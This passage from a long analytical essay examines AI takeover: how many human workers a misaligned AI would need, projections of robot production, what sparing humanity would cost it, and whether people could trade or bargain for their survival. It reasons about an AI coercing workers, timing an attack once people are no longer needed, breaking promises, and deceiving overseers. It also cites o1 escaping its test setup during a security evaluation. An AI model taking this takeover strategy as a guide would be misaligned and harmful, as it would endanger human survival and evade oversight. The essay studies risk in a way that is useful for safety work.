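Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion robots to replace human workers. If the number of robots doubles every year, going from 10 million to 100 million takes only about three years. The doubling time and the date when robots become good enough therefore matter more than the exact number needed.

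The result also depends on how often robots break down. If robots lasted for many years and output doubled yearly, the number at work would be almost twice the latest year's output. If each robot lasted a week and nobody repaired it, only one fifty-second of a year's output would be working at any moment. Keeping 10 million at work would then take 520 million new robots a year, which would require nearly six more doublings of output, or about three to six more years. Repairs would reduce the number of new robots needed. But if each robot needed fixing once a month and a technician could fix 100 a month, a fleet of 10 million would need 100,000 technicians. If those technicians were people, the AI would still depend on them.

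Actual output of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very small base. For 2025, Epoch AI's researchers estimate about 16,000 humanoids, while the market research firm IDC counted around 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up 272% on a year earlier, according to a Smart Analytics Global estimate reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). At that rate, shipments double roughly every six months. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives forecasts of 60,000 for the whole year and 500,000 by 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives a similar figure of 510,000, based on growth of nearly 95% a year. Market analysts therefore expect growth to slow to about one doubling a year.

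It is less clear how the robots are used. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* puts entertainment, performance, data collection and research at more than 60%. These categories may overlap if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire out for shows. Robots used for shows provide little evidence about whether AI could keep a power plant running.

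In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider the six-month doubling time unreliable for the same reason. Buyers mostly wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because most models couldn't do much useful work. Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly learned to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The component that would limit production most is the precision reducer, a gear unit that trades a motor's speed for the force to move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40, so if every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

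On those assumptions, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Highly dexterous hands would make these totals harder to reach, since Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand and might triple the number of reducers per robot. The estimates leave out superintelligent management and robots that help build robots, both of which could speed up production.

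Some evidence supports Cotra's view about brains and bodies. Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that others have built structures underwater and performed surgery. So machines can already do skilled physical work when a competent human controls them. Binder adds that current AI can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. None of this answers Lee's point about durability, because people maintained all those machines.

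### When robots build the factories

Robots could help make more robots, which could speed up robot production. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought, divides the resulting industrial expansion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers in fully autonomous factories, and finally nanotechnology lets very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this expansion to start after AI has begun to speed up its own research, and to be slower at first, because a new AI system can run in millions of copies at once while a new robot design needs years of manufacturing.

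In the first stage, which needs no new robots, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch their work, advise them and coordinate whole industries. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual work would contribute a factor of two, better-run firms three, and office workers moving into manual jobs two, which multiply to twelve before rounding.

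In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill tentatively estimate that once factories could run and copy themselves, the number of robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology. Experience would then make robots cheaper to build, and the researchers expect the rate of growth to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the first doubling takes a year and the rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the whole series takes just under six years. The total is two years if the rate doubles after every doubling, and ten years if it doubles after every five. Physical limits would stop the acceleration at some point. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that complex organisms can reproduce that fast. Davidson and MacAskill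 also discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits on natural resources that might prevent them.

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar starting speed using a different method. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced its workers and it reinvested all its output. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human cognitive work.

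The changeover would take longer, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double for the first time and electricity generation takes about four, while robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He thinks more people might work in factories during this boom.

Binder also shows that a few tasks that only people could do would slow growth very little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The remaining task matters far more for human survival, because an economy could grow almost as fast as a fully automated one and still collapse if everyone died. Nobody could therefore tell from growth figures alone when AI had stopped needing people.

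### Whom the need for workers protects

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers would also need farmers, doctors and builders, and, over the decades, children to replace them. If each worker depended on four other people, the AI would need 250 million people, or about 3% of humanity, and would have no economic need for the rest.

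In practice, the AI's need for essential workers would protect other people too. These workers live among everyone else, and the AI might not know exactly who they are. An engineered virus would kill chip engineers too unless the AI had vaccinated them first. Mass killing could also provoke the survivors to sabotage the machines they maintain.

The number of people an AI needs could fall well before robots could do everything. The first two factors in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate imply that workers directed by AI could be about six times as productive, so eight million might do the work of fifty million. An AI could also talk an unskilled person through a repair, which would make individual experts easier to replace. Cotra and Lee both consider a society in which people with cameras and earpieces do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks such a society would be possible in theory a decade or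 more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

Cotra and Lee differ on how many such workers an AI would need. Cotra suggests it could be thousands, alongside millions of robots. Lee says tens of millions, because the tasks left to people are scattered across the world. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machinery there needs a person to work on it, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

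Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI would need a million people or a thousand to keep its machines running. A few hundred or a few thousand people could live in one guarded place, and enough people might even volunteer, but AI Impacts can reasonably doubt that an AI could coerce every engineer, miner and electrician in the global supply chain. Cotra also notes in Planned Obsolescence that an AI could manipulate or force people into building the infrastructure it lacked, perhaps in secret.

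As long as workers were hard to replace, they would have some bargaining power, since a strike at the power stations could shut the AI down. But it would also cut off electricity to homes and hospitals, hurting the strikers' own families. An AI that had gained control while it still depended on people could order them to build their replacements. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run, not counting those who supply the parts.

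## What would it cost an AI to spare people it no longer needs?

Once machines could replace the last engineers and miners, an AI in control would have no economic reason to keep anyone alive. If people no longer threatened it, it would have little reason to attack them either. They could still die, because enough heavy industry would destroy the conditions they need to survive. Redwood Research thinks that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion.

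### Heat, lost habitats and blocked sunlight

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from human greenhouse gases. Waste heat therefore matters little now, but Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grew by 1% a year, Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from fossil fuels, nuclear reactors or sunlight.

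Energy use that grows 1% a year doubles just over 14 times in a thousand years. Binder and others think an automated economy could double every year, and if its energy use kept pace, those doublings would take about 14 years. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 0.4°C of warming from waste heat after five doublings, 12°C after ten and 70°C after thirteen. The formula assumes a fixed atmosphere, so it leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would add to the warming. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than reactors, but dark panels still absorb some light that the ground would have reflected.

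Factories, mines and solar farms would also take over farmland and forest. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could burn living things for fuel. Working from memory, he estimates that a square metre of biosphere yields ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all living things would give the AI a one-time gain equal to ten days of sunlight. Christiano calls this a rounding error compared with what the AI would gain by not slowing down for people.

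Later on, an AI might build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze behind one. Heat from the collectors might keep Earth warmer than he suggests, but plants can't grow on infrared. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet but also radiate heat back at it. A complete swarm out there would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, describes a partial structure at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun that would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would supply nearly 800 billion times as much power as civilisation uses today.

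Christiano considers a climate wrecked by rapid industrialisation both more plausible and more important than a blocked Sun. It would also come much sooner.

An AI that was content with a few power stations would do none of this. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that if an AI escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, its developers would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, then launched a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer.

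Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that some very capable systems ease off. The Go program AlphaGo often gives away points late in a game it is sure to win, because its objective is to win by any margin. A tenacious AI therefore need not want everything if it can fully achieve its goal. But where many AI systems share power, some of them are enough to start a rapid expansion, unless the others stop them or they all reach an agreement.

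### The price in sunlight

Suppose that an AI encloses the Sun but leaves a gap so that Earth keeps its light. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius, *d*, is the distance from the Sun. Earth intercepts a disc with its own radius, *r*. Its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6,400 km / 300 million km)² ≈ 4.5 parts in 10 billion

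The true figure would be slightly higher because, as another commenter pointed out, Earth would receive infrared from the surrounding collectors as well as its usual sunlight through the gap, so the AI would also have to shield the planet or direct the waste heat elsewhere.

Keeping only the people would take much less power. At 100 watts each, the bodies of eight billion people, like those of the guards in the earlier calculation, need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. That excludes the energy for homes, clean air and the light to grow food. But even the 20 trillion watts that civilisation uses now is only about 5 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

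### The price in time

Redwood Research thinks the largest cost of sparing people would probably be delay. An AI that wanted to keep them alive would have to hold back its industry on Earth until it had moved the hottest and dirtiest parts into space or given people somewhere safe to live. Christiano guesses that this would slow it down by "more like a month than a year", and says people with MIRI's picture of very fast progress should expect hours or days. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Neither estimate comes from a detailed model.

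A month's delay matters to an ambitious AI because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth now could ever reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the reachable volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as roughly one part in 5 billion. A month's delay therefore puts about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

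About three galaxies move out of reach every year, so an AI that delayed by a month would lose a quarter of a galaxy, with billions of stars. But about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and Ord argues in *The precipice* (2020) that the loss relative to that total is what matters. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or the whole project more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion. An AI might well want a month to check its plans anyway.

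Ord's figure would change little if the AI traveled slower than light, down to about 2% of light speed. The AI would reach fewer galaxies, but a delay would put nearly the same share of them out of reach. The figure depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

The Sun has about five billion years left, or 60 billion months, so an AI that never left the solar system and planned to use the Sun to the end would again lose about one part in 60 billion of its energy by starting a month late. The table compares the two cases, using Ord's estimate that the stars within reach give out about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun.

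| What the AI gives up | Share, if it wants only the Sun | Share, if it wants the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 2 in 10³⁵ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 in 10 billion | 4.5 in 10³⁰ |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion |

An AI with plans beyond the solar system would lose practically nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight, so almost all of its loss from sparing people would come from the delay. An AI that wanted only the Sun's energy would lose more by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth than by waiting a month.

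### Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the world they live in. Redwood Research compares three ways to keep people alive. Preserving Earth would take the most resources, but Redwood expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, would take the least, and might need only a trillionth or less. Christiano equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year, so a billionth would be about $100,000 a year.

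An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore keep them alive in the way they would like least. By Redwood Research's definition, uploading people who would not accept it even on reflection counts as killing them.

An AI that cared slightly about people might also be unwilling to pay for shelters. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished caring a little from caring enough, using the example of an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival. That might be enough on today's Earth, where air and a tolerable climate are free. In an economy that was rapidly taking the planet apart, they would be complicated manufactured goods, and a dollar would not buy a place in a space habitat.

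### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky replies that the AI would still lose something by sparing people, even if the amount is small. He calculates that Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he wouldn't give it to a stranger for that reason, or pay a stranger that much for a biscuit. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would do slightly better by closing the gap in its swarm and taking Earth's sunlight too.

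Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had chosen a poor example, since Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, far more than $77. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that Arnault's wealth lets him easily spend $77 on something he wants, but doesn't make him want any particular thing. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

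Another commenter objected that people would only be asking to keep what they already had, not asking the AI for a gift. Most humans think it is worse to take something than to withhold it. An AI without that scruple would still see only a small gain in taking the sunlight.

Yudkowsky grants that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running if something wanted to do that. Redwood Research finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but it agrees with him that people would die if the AI had no motive at all to spare them. The AI would need some motive, perhaps a faint concern for people left over from its training, though sparing them would take so little of its resources that a very weak motive could be enough.

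### When the cost stops being small

Sparing people would take a tiny share of everything the AI could ever have, but a larger share of what it had when waste heat first became deadly. After ten doublings, its industry would use about 1,000 times as much energy as civilisation does today, so supplying people with today's amount would take about a thousandth of its output. An AI that cared mainly about the distant future could ignore that, but one more concerned with the next few years might not.

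An impatient AI would also lose value by delaying. If it values anything it gets a year later 10% less, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by 0.9%, a loss about 500 million times as large as one part in 60 billion. Even if it discounted the future by only a thousandth of 1% a year, it would still lose nearly one part in a million by waiting a month.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that programmers always build a strong discount on the future into their code. But a discount on rewards during training doesn't show how the finished system will weigh the next century against the next week. Redwood Research says that impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An AI that wanted results soon would gain less from a long struggle for power and have more reason to accept a deal with people.

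Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. All AI systems together would lose one part in 60 billion by delaying a month, but one that waits while its rivals don't could lose much more. Suppose two AIs of equal size are expanding into unclaimed territory, and one pauses for a month to protect people. If industry doubles every year, the one that paused ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If industry doubles every week, it ends up a twentieth of its rival's size, and its share would fall from half to about 5% if the two then divided everything in proportion to size.

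The rivals could avoid this by agreeing to all slow down, and each would then lose almost nothing. Redwood Research therefore treats a race as deadly only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by protecting people. Soares doubts that long races would happen, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. An agreement wouldn't necessarily help people, though, because AIs could divide the universe between them and leave humanity out of the negotiations, as one participant in the discussion of his essay pointed out.

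Finally, an AI might slightly prefer to keep people alive but never act on it. People and organisations often neglect minor aims unrelated to their main business, even when those aims would take little effort. A property developer might prefer not to wipe out a rare beetle, but never send anyone to check whether it lives on the site. The energy needed to keep eight billion people alive may be trivial, but the AI would still have to plan their shelter and food, and make sure that the plan worked. Redwood Research considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle small tasks better than human organisations do. If energy use doubled every year, however, the AI would have to act within about a decade, before the heat became deadly to people.

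## Could people trade or bargain for their survival?

An AI that cared nothing for people would still keep them alive if it gained more than it lost by doing so. People could offer it their work, or threaten to fight unless it spared them. The case for work seems strong at first because, under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even the least productive worker has something to sell.

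### Trading with someone who does everything better

The rule is the law of comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo. It says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
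| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

When they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain by trading at a price of two buns per hot dog.

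The law compares trading only with not trading, not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work, but if Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's land and factories, it would do better without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

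People are therefore worth keeping as workers only if they produce more than the AI could make from the same energy, land and materials. Feeding a 100-watt human body takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight, because crops turn less than 1% of sunlight into food. Solar panels on the same fields would produce about 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run one or two of today's leading AI chips day and night. Many people do more valuable work than those chips could while machines can't mend a pipe or wire a building, but far fewer would once capable robots could use the electricity.

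Something similar happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but the work no longer paid for its hay. Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, and they can own the machines that replace them and live on the profits. After a takeover, though, they would keep that income only if the AI respected their property.

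The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for longer than most people expect. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every job. If it has plenty of energy but is short of chips, each hour of chip time it spends steering a repair robot is an hour it can't spend finding primes. It would do better to hire people to look after its servers and pay them in things it can easily spare, such as energy or a vaccine formula. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it needs most, and it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let them "starve in the dark".

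A shortage of chips might not protect people for long. An AI with enough robots could use the energy and land that support people to build more chip factories, and each new factory would make human help less valuable. People could also sell the AI their land and power stations, but Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would lose this reason to trade once it owned both.

### Ants, zinc and the price of labour

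An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't have the problem that prevents people from trading with ants. People can't tell ants what they want, or make an agreement that ants would remember. Sceptics sometimes say that an AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants, but people could use ants' help. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks or chase pests off crops, and a million of them eat only about two kilograms of food a day. Nobody can get this work by force, since killing a colony yields little of value.

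A misaligned AI that could communicate with people might still not trade with them if something else could do the work for less. Similarly, even if ants could talk, people would hire them only for jobs that no machine could do more cheaply. People might also breed ants that ate less and obeyed more, much as they turned wolves into dogs.

Thompson (2025) is more optimistic in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. In his model, an AI can steal what people produce but may have reasons not to take everything. If several AIs compete, people can flee from the greediest, so each has a reason to take less. A single AI that plans ahead would leave people enough to keep producing, as a dictator might, because ruining them would reduce what it could take next year. Even if the AI has no long-term stake in people, they could refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays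 in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

His argument works only as long as the AI wants what people produce. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc that people own. Once its robots could mine zinc more cheaply than people, people could no longer gain anything by threatening to stop mining. A far-sighted AI would then have at least as much reason as a short-sighted one to remove people from the zinc deposits.

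### People as a source of ideas or an object of study

An AI might keep people for their ideas rather than the things they produce. Groups with varied viewpoints often solve problems better, and human minds would differ from the AI's. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a superintelligence benefited from varied advice, it could design AI minds that differed from one another more than people do and used less energy. They add that doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone.

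People might have more to offer as a subject for research. They are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, and an AI interested in how that happens could not easily recreate them once they were gone. But it could learn a great deal from stored genomes, brain scans and historical records, or from a small captive population. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A curious AI might preserve some people, but curiosity alone would give it little reason to preserve all eight billion or to let them live as they chose.

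### Why two sides fight when both would gain from a deal

People with nothing to sell could still do damage, and an AI might give up some resources to avoid it. In the earlier example of a war with even odds that destroys 20% of the resources, each side can expect 40% of the total on average. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%, which is possible because avoiding war saves the 20% that it would have destroyed.

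If the AI's chance of winning a war is *p* and the war would destroy a share *d* of the resources, the AI gains from any settlement that gives it more than *p*(1 − *d*) of the resources. People gain from any settlement that gives it less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The gap between these figures is *d*, so as long as war destroys something, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states fight partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. He also argued that they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, especially if one is growing stronger. Goldstein applies this account to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability, and concludes that both problems would be unusually severe.

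Hidden information causes war when, for example, it leads each side to believe it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total from fighting and refuses anything less. The two demands add up to 112%, so no division can satisfy both.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements, besides the lack of any earlier war between people and AI. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their tests. Some people may also assume that AI can only be an obedient tool, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. The AI could try to correct them by showing what it can do, but a convincing demonstration might cause serious harm or reveal weaknesses that people could fix or exploit.

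### When one side grows stronger every year

Shifting power can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose that the world yields 100 units of resources a year for ten years. A war would permanently reduce this to 80 units, all of which would go to the winner. The AI's chance of winning rises each year until the fourth and then stays the same:

| Year in which war starts | AI's chance of winning | AI's expected units per year | People's expected units per year |
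|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24 | 56 |
| 2 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 70% | 56 | 24 |
| 4 or later | 90% | 72 | 8 |

If people attack in the first year, they can expect 56 units a year, or 560 over the ten years. If they keep the peace, they get at best all 100 units a year for the first three years, because the AI gains by waiting until it is stronger. From the fourth year, the AI insists on the 72 units a year it could expect from a war, which leaves people with 28. Their ten-year total is then 300 + (7 × 28) = 496, so they do better on average by attacking immediately, even with a 30% chance of losing everything.

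A promise that the AI couldn't break would prevent this war. If it guaranteed people 60 units every year, they would get 600 units instead of the 560 they could expect from a war in the first year, and the AI would get 400 instead of 240. But from the fourth year on, the AI would receive 40 units a year by keeping its word and could expect 72 by fighting. People can see this in advance, so they don't believe a promise that the AI could break.

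With these numbers, people gain more from peace if they look ahead seven years or fewer, and more from war if they look ahead eight or more. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rivals may be able to keep adjusting their bargain while power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous. He therefore recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on AI systems improving other AI systems, as well as better ways to measure what AI systems can do.

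Even after a war starts, both sides may prefer to limit it. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 in a limited war and 0.1 in a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore best for each side only if it expects the other to do the same. Human enemies have limited wars by using obvious dividing lines, such as a river, a national border or the difference between soldiers and civilians, and each side has its own cities to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people.

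Goldstein suggests creating dividing lines. People could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing centre they would destroy if that city were attacked. These measures might prevent extinction even if they failed to prevent war. They would do little against an AI that could hide copies of itself around the world or win before anyone could retaliate.

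### Legal rights for AI

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, draws a more hopeful lesson from the theory of war. Strangers, companies and countries all have different goals, yet most of them compromise or trade most of the time because fighting wastes resources. He sees no reason why AIs with different goals from ours should be an exception. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people or escape. His comparison with strangers and companies leaves out the courts and police, who are usually stronger than either party to a dispute, and no such authority would exist to settle disputes between people and a very powerful AI.

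Salib and Goldstein have worked out the case for legal rights in more detail. Under present law, AI systems are property, and their owners may retrain or delete them at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In their example, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore attack, although both would have preferred peace.

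Threatening to punish an AI for attacking does little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because it benefits AI systems at people's expense, and people couldn't convincingly promise to keep respecting it as the systems became more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. A court couldn't enforce a treaty between humanity and AI, because a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. But it could enforce millions of small deals, such as an AI supplying a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 points to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property,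 because it would have something to lose.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion depends heavily on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the AI discounts each exchange by less than 0.06% relative to the one before. At 1%, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 300 points to the AI, far less than attacking.

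In the model, the two sides also cooperate only if neither knows when the exchanges will end. An AI that could predict the year it would stop needing human workers might plan to attack then.

Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade brings peace. Cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other tend to have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they concern people who could remain useful to each other for generations, whereas an AI might find people useful for only a few years.

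One danger is that AI systems would spend their earnings on weapons or on making themselves more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold any right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or full privacy, and grant other rights only to systems that don't build up the means to harm people. They believe that if rights affect the danger at all, they are more likely to reduce it than increase it. They accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win easily and had no use for human work. If the first AI systems considered for rights were that powerful, they expect that people would die whether or not the systems received them.

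### What terms could people get?

An AI that preferred a settlement to a war might still offer very little. It has no selfish reason to give people more than they could make it lose by fighting. If it would lose 0.01% of its resources by killing everyone, it would reject any deal that gave people more than that.

Whether people could live on that depends on how much the AI owns. If it had spread through the solar system, 0.01% would be worth far more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if it controlled only Earth, 0.01% of the land would be about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Montenegro. Eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would need around 4% of the world's land, 400 times as much. An AI might therefore offer to spare only a small part of humanity, or only the people who could do it the most damage.

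People could demand more if they could do more damage. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources that an AI values if the AI took over. Such a system could go off by accident, and people also need many of the things an AI would value, such as power stations. It would do little against an AI that could disable it first.

### Would an AI keep its promises?

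Even a generous settlement would be worthless to people if the AI later broke it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a young AI that people could still shut down. The AI offers people a large share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares advise them to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake. Humans evolved a distaste for cheating in small groups, where a good reputation brought future partners, and they sometimes keep promises even when it no longer benefits them. Training is unlikely to produce exactly the same trait in an AI. Even humans often break their promises when they become much stronger than the other side. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist,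 although Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some colonists mostly kept theirs.

A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep the promise either, because people could no longer punish it for breaking its word. It might want to be known as trustworthy if it had to deal with other AI systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who know nothing about cars. Other AI systems might be able to check its intentions before making a deal, so it could be honest with them and still betray people.

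A sincere AI would struggle to make a deal for the same reason that an honest car salesman can struggle to make a sale. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is more than 80%. If buyers can't tell which salesmen are honest, an honest one may lose the sale because of the dishonest ones. People likewise can't distinguish an AI that will keep its word from one that is lying, or from one that is wrong about what it will want later. The AI could give them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to know whether the tools worked.

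Agents that can read each other's minds could solve this problem. In work MIRI published in 2014, researchers wrote simple programs that could inspect each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could make binding deals in a similar way, but that people understand AI systems far too poorly to make such deals with them.

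Their argument is strongest against a single large bargain in which people give up their power first and the AI does its part afterwards. It is weaker against small exchanges that both sides complete while people can still enforce them. For example, an AI could hand over a cure for a disease before people gave it more computing time. But it can't deliver people's survival in advance, because people need the AI to keep sparing them after it becomes stronger than they are.

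Yudkowsky and Soares expect that some weaker AI systems would keep deals, particularly if developers had trained them to talk like honourable people. They doubt that this would last as the systems became more intelligent. A superintelligence might not feel bound by a promise that a simpler version of itself had sincerely made, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

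## Might a misaligned AI care about people a little?

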